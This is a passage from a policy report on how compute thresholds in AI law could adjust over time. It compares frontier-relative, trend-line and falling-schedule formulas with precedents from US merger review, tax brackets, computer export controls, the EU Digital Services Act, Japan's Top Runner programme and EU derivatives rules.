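Another part of the rule worked like a trend line. It capped the computing power that certain approved foreign data-centre companies could install in each country, and the cap rose each quarter on a timetable published up to 2027, from the equivalent of about 40,000 H100 chips to about 320,000. The bureau aimed to keep these companies about twelve months behind the cluster size that the most advanced models would need. Epoch AI's trends suggest that the gap would have widened. Spending on the largest cluster was growing about threefold a year and price-performance 1.3-fold, so the leading cluster would have become about fifteen times as powerful in two years, while the cap rose eightfold. But companies knew the cap years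 ahead, which would not be possible under a formula based on someone else's next training run.

The Commerce Department announced in May 2025, just before the main compliance date of 15 May, that it would rescind the rule, and AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists it as defunct. Companies never had to comply with it, so nobody has seen how a moving limit of this kind works in practice.

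### Who knows the size of the largest run?

A formula based on F needs a reliable figure for F, because any error carries over into the threshold. The leading developers mostly keep their training compute secret. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, eight have no compute estimate, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and only nine have one that Epoch AI considers precise. For several of the others, Epoch AI inferred compute from test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the results were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average.

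The figure for Grok 3 is one of the precise ones because xAI and its owner, Elon Musk, talked publicly about their chips and training time. Without those statements, the largest known run in early March 2025 would have been GPT-4.5, at 6.4 × 10^25, and F/10 would have been about a seventh as large, at 6.4 × 10^24 instead of 4.6 × 10^25.

A regulator that can demand compute figures, as the EU's AI Office can, would be in a better position but would still depend on what developers tell it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that no jurisdiction has set up an independent technical check on reported compute, or on whether developers have reported every run. The largest run may also belong to a foreign company that has no obligations to the regulator. Publishing a threshold of F/10 would also reveal how much compute the leader used, since anyone could multiply it by ten.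 A threshold based on the median of several runs, or on a trend line, would hide that figure better.

Developers would also have reasons to understate their compute. Suppose the threshold is 10% of the largest run, and the leader's largest run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the leader reports 10^26, the threshold is 10^25 instead of 5 × 10^25. The leader has to comply either way, but rivals whose models used between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP now have to comply as well.

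A company can also gain by overstating its largest run. Suppose that run took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the company sells a smaller model trained with 4 × 10^25. The threshold should be 3 × 10^25, which puts the smaller model in scope. Reporting 5 × 10^26 would raise the threshold to 5 × 10^25 and take the model out of scope. The company might not have to lie to do this. Erben and colleagues note that the parameter-based and hardware-based methods of counting can differ by up to a factor of two, so it could choose the method with the higher result. It could also announce a very large model and never release it.

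Training a bigger model just to raise the threshold would rarely be worthwhile, since 5 × 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 160,000 H100s for 90 days on the earlier chip assumptions. Loose accounting is a more realistic danger. A regulator can prevent much of it by prescribing one accounting method, auditing the few runs that determine the threshold, and ignoring any run it can't check. However, ignoring a genuine foreign run would set the threshold too low.

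### What developers can plan for

Erben and colleagues warn that a formula based on the largest run makes planning difficult. But the largest run to date can never get smaller, so F/10 can only stay the same or rise, unless someone corrects an earlier figure. A developer who plans a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP when the threshold is 5 × 10^25 can be confident that the threshold won't drop below its run during training. A developer whose planned run is above the threshold may prepare for duties that disappear before the model is ready, as would have happened in February 2025 to a developer planning a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. That wastes money on compliance but doesn't expose anyone to a fine.

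A top-N rule based on the previous year can lower the threshold, because the Nth-largest run of a quiet year may be smaller than that of the year before. A trend line is the easiest to plan around, since anyone can calculate the threshold for any future date, provided the regulator doesn't keep re-estimating the growth rate G.

### Efficient models below the threshold

None of the three formulas accounts for better training methods. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched Grok 3 in MIRI's data within about a week, but Epoch AI estimates that it took about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is below the F/10 threshold of 4.6 × 10^25 that Grok 3 had just set. The formula would therefore probably have excluded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although Epoch AI's range for the model, 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26, extends above the threshold.

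How far behind the frontier is a model at F/10? Suppose the largest runs grow by a factor G a year and algorithmic progress is *g* a year, so the capability of the largest run improves as if its compute had grown by G × *g*. A model trained today with a tenth of F then matches the largest run from

ln 10 / ln(G × *g*)

years ago. With G at 4.5 and *g* at 3, that is about eleven months. If *g* is 10, which is Ho's current best guess, it is about seven. The faster methods improve, the closer the exempt models are to the frontier, which is the opposite of what a regulator would want.

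To cover every model that matches the frontier of two years ago, a regulator has to divide F by (G × *g*)^2, which is about 180 with the lower estimate of *g* and about 2,000 with the higher one. The corrected threshold still rises with the largest run, but it starts much lower and covers many more models. Setting it also requires an estimate of algorithmic progress, which the frontier-relative formula was supposed to avoid. An error in that estimate matters less here than in a falling schedule, because it doesn't compound every year as long as the two-year lag stays fixed.

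A different problem arises if leading developers stop making training runs bigger and put their extra compute into answering questions instead. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that this use of compute has already become more important relative to pre-training, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing thresholds don't cover it. F would stop growing while the leaders' systems continued to improve, so F/10 would stay fixed and many followers would cross it, as they did in 2024. A trend line would keep rising and eventually pass the leaders' own training runs, so a regulator using one would need the power to stop it.

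## Thresholds that adjust automatically in merger review and tax law

No company has ever had to comply with an indexed compute threshold, so the best evidence on how indexed thresholds work comes from older fields of law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has recalculated the size at which companies must report a merger every year since 2005, and income tax brackets have risen with inflation since 1985. Congress left several other tax thresholds fixed, and these show what happens without indexation.

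### The merger threshold

Until the 1970s, American companies could merge first and deal with the authorities afterwards. Separating companies that had already merged was slow. In one case described in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (Stapp, 2019), the government's challenge to a gas company's purchase of its only potential rival lasted 17 years and reached the Supreme Court seven times. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 therefore requires companies planning a large deal to notify the FTC and the Department of Justice and then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing it. Like a compute threshold, this gives regulators time to look before a step that is hard to reverse. The size of a deal decides only whether the companies have to report it, and the authorities can challenge a deal of any size.

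The 1976 Act exempted most deals below $15 million, and Congress left that figure alone for 24 years. Consumer prices roughly tripled in the meantime, so the Act covered smaller and smaller deals in real terms. In December 2000, Congress raised the figure to $50 million with effect from February 2001, which made up the lost ground in one step. It also tied the new figure to gross national product (GNP), the total yearly output of a country's residents and companies:

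threshold = $50 million × GNP in the latest year to 30 September / GNP in the year to 30 September 2003.

Under the U.S. Code, adjustments to the merger review thresholds began with the fiscal years after September 2004. Congress borrowed the method from an older rule about people sitting on the boards of two competing companies. Under that rule, the thresholds rise or fall with GNP, as determined by the Department of Commerce, and the FTC must publish the new figures by 31 January.

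| In force from | Threshold | Multiple of the 2001 figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $50 million | 1.00 |
| 2005 | $53.1 million | 1.06 |
| 2009 | about $65 million | 1.30 |
| 2010 | about $63 million | 1.27 |
| 2022 | $101 million | 2.02 |
| 2025 | $126.4 million | 2.53 |
| 2026 | $133.9 million | 2.68 |

The FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2005) gives the first adjustment, and its 2026 notice of the same title gives the latest. The drop in 2010 followed the recession. The threshold has risen by an average of about 4.6 per cent a year since the base year.

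The FTC's published figures are consistent with rounding up to the next $100,000. In 2005, for example, it raised $1 billion to $1,061.3 million and $10 million to $10.7 million. It calculates each year's thresholds from the original amounts, so rounding errors don't build up.

The FTC published its 2026 notice, which fills less than two pages, on 16 January, and the new threshold took effect on 17 February. Each new figure applies to deals that close on or after its effective date, regardless of when the companies signed them. Two companies that agreed a $130 million deal in January 2026 could therefore avoid filing by waiting until 17 February to close it.

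The threshold could have been tied to consumer prices instead of GNP. Prices have risen by about 75 per cent since 2003, so it would now be a little under $90 million. A GNP index keeps the threshold at the same share of a growing economy, much as a frontier-relative compute threshold stays at the same share of the largest run. A price index would have kept it at the same real deal size, as a compute threshold that falls on a schedule stays at the same level of capability. The 2026 notice uses both indexes for filing fees, adjusting the size bands by GNP and the fees themselves by consumer prices.

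### What happened to the deals below the line

The amendment exempted a large group of deals at once, so economists could study what companies did when they no longer had to report. In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) compared deals that companies had to report throughout 1994 to 2011 with deals they had to report only before 2001. He split each group into horizontal mergers and all others. Horizontal mergers are between companies in the same industry and are more likely to reduce competition. If the exemption encouraged companies to buy their rivals, horizontal mergers should have increased relative to other mergers after 2001, but only among the newly exempt deals.

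The yearly averages below come from Wollmann (2018), in *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”*. They leave out 2001 itself.

| Yearly average | Newly exempt deals, 1994–2000 | Newly exempt deals, 2002–2011 | Deals still reportable, 1994–2000 | Deals still reportable, 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notifications | 1,732 | 5 | 1,240 | 950 |
| Investigations | 160 | 12 | 286 | 250 |
| Completed mergers | 2,128 | 1,595 | 1,536 | 1,271 |

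The authorities investigated about 7.5 per cent of deals in the newly exempt group before the change and less than 1 per cent afterwards. Mergers became less common in both this group and the group of larger deals, but horizontal mergers rose sharply relative to other mergers only in the newly exempt group. Wollmann estimates that the exemption led to about 324 extra horizontal mergers a year. The American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) puts the output affected over ten years at more than $50 billion. The result held when Wollmann excluded the software industry and when he excluded deals above $150 million.

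Wollmann attributes almost all of the increase to lost deterrence. Rivals who expect the authorities to block a merger don't propose it, so counting blocked deals greatly understates the benefit of a reporting duty. The authorities blocked only about 13 deals a year before 2001 and 9 a year after.

Stapp accepts that the higher threshold led to more mergers, but not that it did harm. The industry codes in the study are often far broader than the markets companies compete in, so two companies with the same code may not be rivals. Some of the extra mergers may have made companies more efficient. Companies and the authorities also saved the cost of the filings. Wollmann wrote that his findings don't settle which policy is better.

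Wollmann's later paper *How to Get Away with Merger* answers part of this objection for one industry. It examines about 4,000 changes of ownership at American dialysis clinics between 1996 and 2017, of which companies had to report about half. When a reportable purchase would have left a local market highly concentrated, the FTC forced a sale of clinics in up to 90 per cent of cases. It almost never did so when the purchase was exempt, even if one company ended up with every clinic in the area. After exempt purchases that greatly increased concentration, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86 per cent. Wollmann estimates that making every dialysis merger reportable would have brought benefits of about $2.1 billion and cost the government about $10 million. This estimate leaves out the companies' compliance costs, and dialysis is an unusually favourable case for wider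 reporting because patients have to use a clinic nearby. Research on hospital mergers has found no evidence that prices rose more, on average, after unreported deals than after reported ones.

Most deals now escape review, which CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021) attributes to the rising threshold. Most of the change came from the 2001 increase, however, which removed over a thousand deals a year from the system. The yearly increases since 2005 have only kept the threshold in line with the economy. But a single dialysis clinic is worth $3 million to $5 million, and a merger of two neighbouring clinics harms patients just as much when GNP is higher, so raising the threshold with GNP moves it in the wrong direction for harms of this kind.

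The same applies to a frontier-relative compute threshold if legislators want to cover a fixed capability, and that threshold would move much faster. In 2001, Congress raised the merger threshold three- to fivefold, depending on which part of the old test applied. A compute threshold that followed the largest training runs would rise 4.5-fold every year.

Wollmann's work also gives a reason to doubt that regulators can safely exempt smaller models as long as they can still act against individual ones. American authorities could still challenge small mergers, but they stopped doing so because they no longer heard about the deals in time. Likewise, the European Commission can use its power to designate models below the EU's threshold only if it notices them. That is easier than noticing small mergers is for the FTC, because developers usually advertise their models.

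A higher threshold can hide the information regulators need to judge it. Wollmann, in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, found that buyers didn't disclose the price in about 60 per cent of more than 123,000 mergers. After 2001, mergers with undisclosed prices increased by nearly 50 per cent relative to the others. From the buyers' accounts, he inferred that most of these deals were worth between $10 million and $100 million, so companies would have had to report most of them under the original Act. Including them more than doubled his estimate of the output affected by exempt horizontal mergers. A company has a reason to keep the price of an exempt deal quiet, and a developer just below a compute threshold would have a similar reason not to disclose its training compute.

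Companies may also price deals exactly at the threshold. Wollmann found 293 deals priced at exactly $50 million, compared with five to ten in each neighbouring $100,000 band, although he attributes this to a preference for round numbers. The Act forbids parties to manipulate a deal's value to avoid filing. A compute law would need a similar rule, for example against splitting one training run into two.

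### Income tax brackets

The rate of US income tax rises in steps, called brackets. Without indexation, workers whose pay rises only as fast as prices move into higher brackets and pay a larger share of their income, although they can't buy any more than before. This is known as bracket creep. In the Economic Recovery Tax Act of 1981, Congress ordered the Treasury to raise the brackets with the consumer price index from 1985 onwards. In outline, the calculation is

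bracket limit = base amount × average price index in the 12 months to August / average price index in the base year.

For married couples, the law rounds the increase down to a multiple of $50. As with the merger threshold, the calculation starts from the base amount each year, so the rounding doesn't accumulate and costs a taxpayer a few dollars at most.

The IRS (2026), the federal tax agency, announced the 2027 figures for almost 70 tax provisions on 5 November, almost two months before the new brackets applied. The brackets rose by about 3.2 per cent, according to NerdWallet's *IRS Announces 2027 Income Tax Brackets, Updated Standard Deduction*, and the upper limit of the 12 per cent bracket for a married couple went from $100,800 to $104,050. Anyone can calculate the new brackets even before the announcement, once the August price figures come out in September. CBS News' *See how your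 income tax bracket could change for 2027* published a projection by Bloomberg before the IRS announced the figures.

In 2017, Congress changed the inflation adjustment for tax brackets from the ordinary consumer price index to the chained index, starting with the 2018 tax year. The chained index accounts for people switching to cheaper goods when relative prices change, which the ordinary index mostly does not, so it usually rises more slowly, by about a quarter of a percentage point a year. After ten years, the brackets are about 2.5 per cent lower than they would have been. The switch therefore amounted to a gradual tax increase, even though both indices come from the same statistical office and economists broadly agree on how they differ. The estimates of algorithmic progress that a compute law would have to choose between differ by far more, ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

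Statisticians also revise the chained index for about a year after they first publish it, a problem that a compute index would share. Under the tax code, the IRS uses the latest figures available on the day the August index first appears, and later revisions don't change that year's brackets.

### Thresholds that Congress left fixed

Several taxes show what happens when thresholds stay put while incomes rise.

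| Tax | Threshold | People affected early on | People affected later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative minimum tax | Exemption without automatic indexation until 2013 | About 20,000 taxpayers in 1970, under its forerunner | About 4 million in 2012, and about 30 million had Congress not intervened |
| Tax on Social Security benefits | $25,000 for single people and $32,000 for couples since 1984 | Fewer than one beneficiary in ten in 1984 | About half by the mid-2010s |
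| Net investment income tax | $200,000 for single people and $250,000 for couples since 2013 | About 3 million tax returns in 2013 | About 7 million in 2021 |

The alternative minimum tax is a second calculation of income tax that allows fewer deductions, and taxpayers owe whichever amount is higher. Congress introduced its forerunner in 1969 after learning that 155 people with high incomes had paid no income tax. By the 2000s, the tax threatened millions of middle-income families, partly because of inflation and partly because tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 had reduced the ordinary tax. Congress responded by repeatedly passing temporary increases in the exemption. It passed the increase for 2012 on 1 January 2013, after the tax year had ended. Until then, about 26 million people didn't know whether they owed the tax.

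The 2012 patch to the alternative minimum tax was the last, because the same law made the exemption permanent and indexed it to prices. Indexation kept the tax from reaching many more people, but it didn't undo the earlier spread, and about 5 million people still paid the tax in 2017. That fell to about 200,000 the next year, after Congress raised the exemption substantially. Indexation preserves whatever coverage a law has when indexing begins, even if that coverage resulted from decades of drift. A legislature that adds an index to a compute threshold several years old should therefore reset the threshold first.

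Congress has never adjusted the two lower amounts for Social Security. If they had kept up with prices since 1984, a single person with income below about $75,000 would now owe no tax on benefits. Fixed thresholds can suit a legislature that wants a tax to reach more people without voting for an increase. But inflation isn't the only reason these taxes reach more people. Real incomes also rose, and 2021 was an exceptional year for capital gains, which brought more investors into the net investment income tax. Fox 5 Atlanta's *IRS announces higher standard deductions for 2027* reports that some of the provisions the IRS reviews each year also remain fixed, such as the income range of $80,000 to $90,000 over which single people lose a tax credit for education.

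Congress kept patching the alternative minimum tax because people who owed more under a fixed threshold could see it on their tax returns and complain. Complaints about a compute threshold would be more one-sided. Developers who cross it because hardware has become cheaper have a strong reason to ask for a higher one, but when an efficient model with dangerous capabilities stays below it, no one gets a notice that would prompt them to ask for a lower one.

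### Which of these conditions compute can meet

Four things made indexation work for mergers and tax brackets: an official statistic, a mechanical calculation, small yearly changes and publication in advance.

The merger and tax thresholds adjust using official statistics. The Department of Commerce measures GNP and the Bureau of Labor Statistics measures prices. Both would do so even if the merger and tax laws didn't exist, and neither enforces those laws. No merging company or taxpayer is large enough to shift the result noticeably. Compute has no such statistic, and any index would depend on figures from a few developers whom the law covers. If a private research group calculated the index, it would also be unclear whether its figures may bind a public agency.

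Some parts of AI law could use an existing index today. The $500 million revenue test in the American state laws is a fixed sum, like the tax thresholds, and it will cover more companies as prices rise. If it grew at the merger threshold's average rate, it would reach about $780 million after ten years. Legislators could tie it to GNP with the FTC's formula and avoid a smaller version of the problem the alternative minimum tax had.

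Of these conditions, a mechanical calculation is the easiest for compute to meet. Dividing a threshold by an index is no harder than multiplying $50 million by a ratio, and a regulator could publish the result in a notice as short as the FTC's.

Old data do little harm when the statistic changes slowly. The merger threshold that took effect in February 2026 uses GNP for the year to September 2025. It will probably stay in force until February 2027, when its data will be more than 16 months old and, at normal growth, it will be about 6 per cent too low. If compute thresholds followed the same calendar, one designed to fall with algorithmic progress of threefold a year would be about 4.5 times too high by then, and one meant to follow the largest training runs would be about eight times too low.

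Small changes to a threshold also give companies little to gain from waiting. In early 2026, only companies with deals between $126.4 million and $133.9 million could avoid a filing by waiting for the higher threshold. A regulator whose compute threshold fell threefold a year would have to lower it about every 19 days to keep each step as small as the merger threshold's 5.9 per cent rise in 2026.

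Thirty days' notice of a new threshold is enough for a merger, because the parties can delay closing while they file. It isn't enough for a training run that lasts months, and longer notice would mean basing the threshold on even older data. The FTC's rule that the threshold in effect at closing applies would also cause trouble if a compute threshold fell over time, because developers would take on new duties in the middle of a run.

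A legislature could avoid relying on a statistic by writing the yearly adjustment factor into the law, but it would have to correct the factor whenever the forecast behind it proved wrong. Congress took 24 years to correct the original merger threshold, and it passed temporary fixes to the alternative minimum tax for more than a decade before indexing it.

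## Moving thresholds in technical regulation: computer exports, platforms and energy efficiency

Merger and tax thresholds follow statistics that change by a few per cent a year. The closest precedent for something that changes much faster is the American limit on computer exports. Companies need a licence to sell computers above a certain speed to countries such as China and Russia. Officials have raised that speed about a dozen times since the early 1990s, each time by decision rather than by formula.

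### The limit on computer exports

Fast computers help governments design weapons, simulate nuclear explosions and break codes. The Commerce Department measured computer performance in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, which is a speed, whereas AI laws count total operations. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, noted that a higher figure meant more raw power but didn't measure how well a machine would do a given job.

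In January 1996, officials sorted countries into four tiers. Companies could sell freely to close allies in Tier 1 and almost nothing to Tier 4 countries such as Iran. Most of the argument concerned Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel.

| Date | Limit above which a computer needed a licence | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | 7.7-fold |
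| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS (Tier 3, civilian buyers) | 4.7-fold |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS (Tier 3, civilian buyers) | 1.8-fold |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS (Tier 3, civilian buyers) | 1.6-fold |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS (Tier 3, all buyers) | 1.4-fold |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS (Tier 3) | 3.0-fold |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS (Tier 3) | 2.2-fold |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (Tier 3) | New measure |
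| September 2016 | 12.5 weighted teraflops | 1.6-fold, from 8.0 |
| September 2017 | 16 weighted teraflops | 1.3-fold |
| March 2023 | 70 weighted teraflops | 2.4-fold, from 29 |

The dates from 1999 to 2002 are announcement dates. Most of the MTOPS figures come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a study for Congress. The 85,000 limit comes from vLex's copy of the January 2001 rule, and the 2017 figure comes from WorldECR (2017).

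The civilian limit for Tier 3 stayed at 7,000 MTOPS for three and a half years, then rose 27-fold over the next two and a half years. In July 1999, the Clinton administration promised to review it every six months.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) describes how officials chose the August 2000 limit. Officials asked computer makers what they expected to sell within about six months. The fastest mass-market chip ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, and the industry expected one of 6,100 that autumn. Companies planned to sell eight-processor computers with a speed of 26,000 MTOPS widely in early 2001, so officials set the limit slightly higher, at 28,000.

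The limit on computer exports was based on what buyers could easily get rather than on what was dangerous. Officials argued that they couldn't control a machine that companies sold by the tens of thousands. For a similar reason, the 2025 AI Diffusion rule exempted closed models smaller than the largest open model.

Popular products continued to determine the limit. McLoughlin and Fergusson cite a report that the 2002 increase was a response to Intel's new Itanium chip, because a common server with 32 of them ran at 190,000 MTOPS, exactly the new limit. Twenty years later, servers with 32 processors were again approaching the limit, by then 29 weighted teraflops. In *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security gave this as a reason for raising the limit to 70, which would leave room for "a few years' growth". The bureau expected no change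 in the number of licence applications, because the new limit only kept pace with the technology.

### Congress asks for reasons

Some officials and members of Congress worried that the limit was rising too fast. In the 1990s, American computers had turned up at a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and a Chinese military institute. In November 1997, Congress added two safeguards for Tier 3 in a defence act for the 1998 budget year.

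US controls on computer exports also had a second threshold, below the licensing limit. A company selling a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS had to notify the Commerce Department, which passed the notice to the Defense, Energy and State departments and the arms control agency within 24 hours. If any of them objected within ten days, the company needed a licence even though its computer was below the licensing limit. An AI law with two thresholds could likewise let officials decide case by case whether to impose the heavier duties on models between the two.

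The second was a duty to justify changes. The President could raise the notification threshold only after sending Congress a report. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, each report had to show whether other countries already sold computers between the old and new levels, list all their potential military uses, and assess how those uses would affect American security. The new threshold took effect after 180 days, which Congress cut to 60 in October 2000.

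Because of the wait, the two thresholds soon diverged. In August 2000, the licensing limit rose immediately to 28,000 MTOPS, but the notification threshold stayed at 12,500 until 26 February 2001 (Federal Register, *Revisions to License Exception CTP*, 2000). For six months, companies had to notify the government about machines that officials had already described as impossible to control.

International agreement added further delay. The United States sets these limits with about 40 other countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates export controls and changes its lists by consensus each December. Its members agreed to raise the limit in December 2009, but the President's report didn't reach Congress until February 2011, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. They agreed on a limit of 70 weighted teraflops in December 2021, but American exporters couldn't use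 it until March 2023.

A fifteen-month delay is tolerable for computers whose speed doubles every few years. A compute threshold with the same delay would be several times too high or too low by the time it took effect, which is the same problem the merger calendar would cause.

### What the auditors found

GAO criticised the increases every time it reviewed them. *Export Controls* (1998) found that the Stanford University study behind the 1996 limits lacked evidence for its claim that the computers were impossible to control. In early 2000, GAO couldn't assess the 1999 increase because neither law nor regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable", the terms used to justify it.

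Its sharpest criticism came in December 2000, when it called the whole system ineffective. The limit applied to each machine, but buyers could link many cheap computers into a cluster. Engineers had used ordinary parts to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit. The President's reports mentioned clusters but did not mention that they exceeded the new limit.

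GAO also found that the August 2000 report covered only 22 of the 172 military uses that an earlier government-funded study had identified for computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Forty-seven of the 172 uses needed machines between the old limit of 20,000 MTOPS and the new one. The report didn't assess how any particular use would affect American security.

Officials had a reasonable defence, because a lower limit on single machines would mostly have cost American companies sales if China could build a 70,000-MTOPS cluster from parts on sale anywhere. The Defense Department later argued that the number of military uses and the speed of change made a complete list impractical. But staff at Los Alamos, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, so a ready-made machine still had an advantage. A computer that is obsolete for the American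 military can also still be useful to another country. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat an anecdote that engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a 958-MTOPS machine, far below any limit after 1994.

The threshold therefore rose because the old limit was hard to enforce, which had little to do with risk. Officials could not show that the newly exempt computers were harmless. A law that raises a compute threshold because too many models exceed it would have the same weakness unless it also required the regulator to test those models.

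The duty to give reasons didn't stop the increases. GAO wrote in *Export Controls and High Performance Computers* (2006) that the latest report again failed to meet the three requirements, and that officials couldn't document how they had arrived at the new figure. Of 29 computers that companies had needed a licence to export since 2002, 28 would no longer need one. Commerce and Defense disputed the criticism and said they had compared systems using government, industry and intelligence data. The new limit took effect anyway. Congress had given itself time to object but hadn't made the change depend on the quality of the report.

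Congress was also reluctant to end the controls. In January 2001, President Clinton supported ending them because nobody had a meaningful measure to base them on, but the 1998 act required him to keep them. In May 2003, the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the relevant part of the act.

### Why the measure itself had to change

MTOPS became misleading as computers changed. It depended heavily on a chip's clock rate, the number of cycles it completes per second. It did not measure how quickly the chip could fetch data from memory or how processors exchanged data. In December 1997, a group of government, industry and university experts found that computers' real performance could differ by a factor of two from the performance implied by their MTOPS.

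The calculation also counted operations on short numbers, which ordinary chips could by then do quickly for video and sound. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), this overstated the scientific power of cheap machines by as much as a factor of two. Vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, were more useful for weapons work but scored too low by comparison.

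The bureau replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance, which counts only operations on long numbers of 64 bits or more and gives vector processors more weight:

APP = sum over all processors of (*w* × *r*).

Here *r* is a processor's top speed in trillions of 64-bit operations per second, *w* is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others, and the result is in weighted teraflops. With the limit at 0.75, a computer without vector processors could reach 2.5 trillion operations per second before its maker needed a licence, while a vector machine could reach only about 0.83 trillion. The bureau chose the weights as rough averages from performance tests and called the 0.3 an approximation.

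Changing the measure took a decade, far longer than the weeks or months it had taken to change the number. The Stanford study had already described MTOPS as a poor basis for export control in 1995. GAO, the Defense Science Board and a Washington think tank all recommended dropping it in 2000 and 2001, but they didn't agree on a replacement. Counting processors required an agreed definition of a processor, and including memory speed or connections required more confidential data from manufacturers. The new measure didn't solve the cluster problem, because the limit still applied to machines sold one at a time.

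Compute thresholds partly avoid the cluster problem because FLOP counts add up across the chips in a training run. But AI laws count an operation on short numbers the same as one on long numbers, as MTOPS largely did, and developers increasingly train models with short numbers. A legislature that writes "FLOP" into a statute may need many years to replace it. The 1998 act still refers to the performance measure that officials abandoned in 2006, but the Commerce Department uses the new measure in its reports to Congress under that act.

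Officials also lost track of some thresholds. In 2006, the bureau found that one section of its regulations still used an old figure of 500 MTOPS, which everyone had missed through several increases. Another control still began at 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386 chip from the 1980s. An AI law that needs the same threshold in several places should define it once and refer back to it.

### Platforms with 45 million users

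The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 imposes its heaviest duties, such as yearly risk assessments and independent audits, on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. That was about 10 per cent of the EU's population in 2020, and the threshold moves only when that population has changed significantly.

Under Article 33, the European Commission must adjust the figure if the population rises or falls by at least 5 per cent from its 2020 level, or from its level at the last adjustment. The Commission must reset the figure to 10 per cent of the population, rounded to the nearest million or so. It does this by delegated act, to which Parliament or the Council can object. The EU had about 448 million people in 2020, so the population would have to change by about 22 million to require an adjustment. By 2025 it had grown by two or three million,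 so the figure hasn't changed.

Platforms must publish their user numbers at least every six months. The Commission designates each very large platform individually, and the company has four months from notification to prepare before the duties start. A platform leaves the list only after staying below the threshold for a full year, so a platform near it doesn't go in and out of scope with every count.

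The 5 per cent band works because population changes slowly. For compute, updating the threshold each time the compute used in the largest training run doubled would be more practical, and would mean an update about every five and a half months.

The difficulties have been with counting users rather than with the threshold. The fashion retailer Zalando argued that only about 31 million of its 83 million users should count, because it sells many products itself and the act covers only what other sellers offer on its site. In September 2025, the EU's General Court upheld the Commission's decision to count all 83 million, since Zalando couldn't show which users had seen only its own products. A week later, the same court annulled the Commission's decisions on the supervision fees that Meta and TikTok owed, because the Commission had set out its method of counting users in those decisions instead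 of in a delegated act. A power to revise a compute threshold should therefore also cover the method of counting FLOP.

### Japan's Top Runner programme

Japan's government began the Top Runner programme in 1999 to make cars and appliances use less energy. It works like a frontier-relative threshold with a long delay. For each kind of product, economy ministry officials find the most efficient model on the market and, with help from an advisory committee, estimate how much further the technology could improve. They then set a standard at or above that model's efficiency and give manufacturers a target year, usually three to ten years away. When the target year arrives, officials can start again from the new best product.

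The standard applies to the average efficiency of the units a manufacturer sells in each category, so the company can keep selling a cheap, inefficient refrigerator if it sells enough efficient ones. If the average falls short, the ministry can advise the company to improve, publish its name and finally order it to comply.

The long notice makes the programme easy to plan for, but officials can misjudge a fast-moving technology. They expected computer manufacturers to cut power use per unit of computing speed by 83 per cent between 1997 and 2005, but the manufacturers cut it by about 99 per cent. The programme measured computing speed by the same composite figure as the American export limit, and that figure was rising quickly in ordinary machines.

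A compute threshold set this way would also be out of date by the time it took effect. Suppose a regulator in 2026 found the smallest training run that had reached a reference capability, and made its size the threshold for 2029. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the threshold would be 27 times too high when it took effect. The regulator could allow for expected progress, as the Japanese ministry does, but the threshold would then depend on the same uncertain estimates as one that falls on a schedule.

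Refrigerators used much less electricity under Japan's official test than in people's homes, and Japan revised the test in 2006.

### Triggers for review in derivatives rules

The EU's rules on derivatives separate the decision to review a threshold from the decision to change it. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as gas or a currency. A company with large positions in them must clear them through a central body that stands between buyer and seller and covers the loss if either fails. The thresholds are amounts in euros, based on the value of what the contracts refer to. Once a year, a company calculates its average position over the previous twelve months. If that average exceeds a threshold, the company has four months to arrange clearing.

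The thresholds are in euros, so a company can cross one without trading more. When energy prices rose sharply in 2022, contracts for the same quantity of gas were worth much more, and energy companies moved towards the threshold for commodities. That threshold had been €3 billion since 2013, and the Commission raised it to €4 billion in November 2022. A 2024 amendment to the EU's derivatives law called for a mechanism that triggers a review after large price movements.

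On 14 July 2026, the Commission adopted a delegated regulation that adds such a mechanism in a new Article 11b (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). The regulation also sets new thresholds for a financial company's total positions and for positions that no central body has cleared. If neither Parliament nor the Council objects, it takes effect 20 days after publication. It is too early to tell whether the triggers work.

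Such a trigger would suit compute thresholds because it relies less on imperfect data. A wrong estimate of algorithmic progress changes every developer's duties if it feeds directly into a formula, but only takes up some of the regulator's time if it triggers a review. A law could, for example, require a review when the number of covered models passes 20. Because a trigger doesn't force the regulator to change anything, the law would also need a deadline for the review and a duty to publish reasons for leaving the threshold unchanged.

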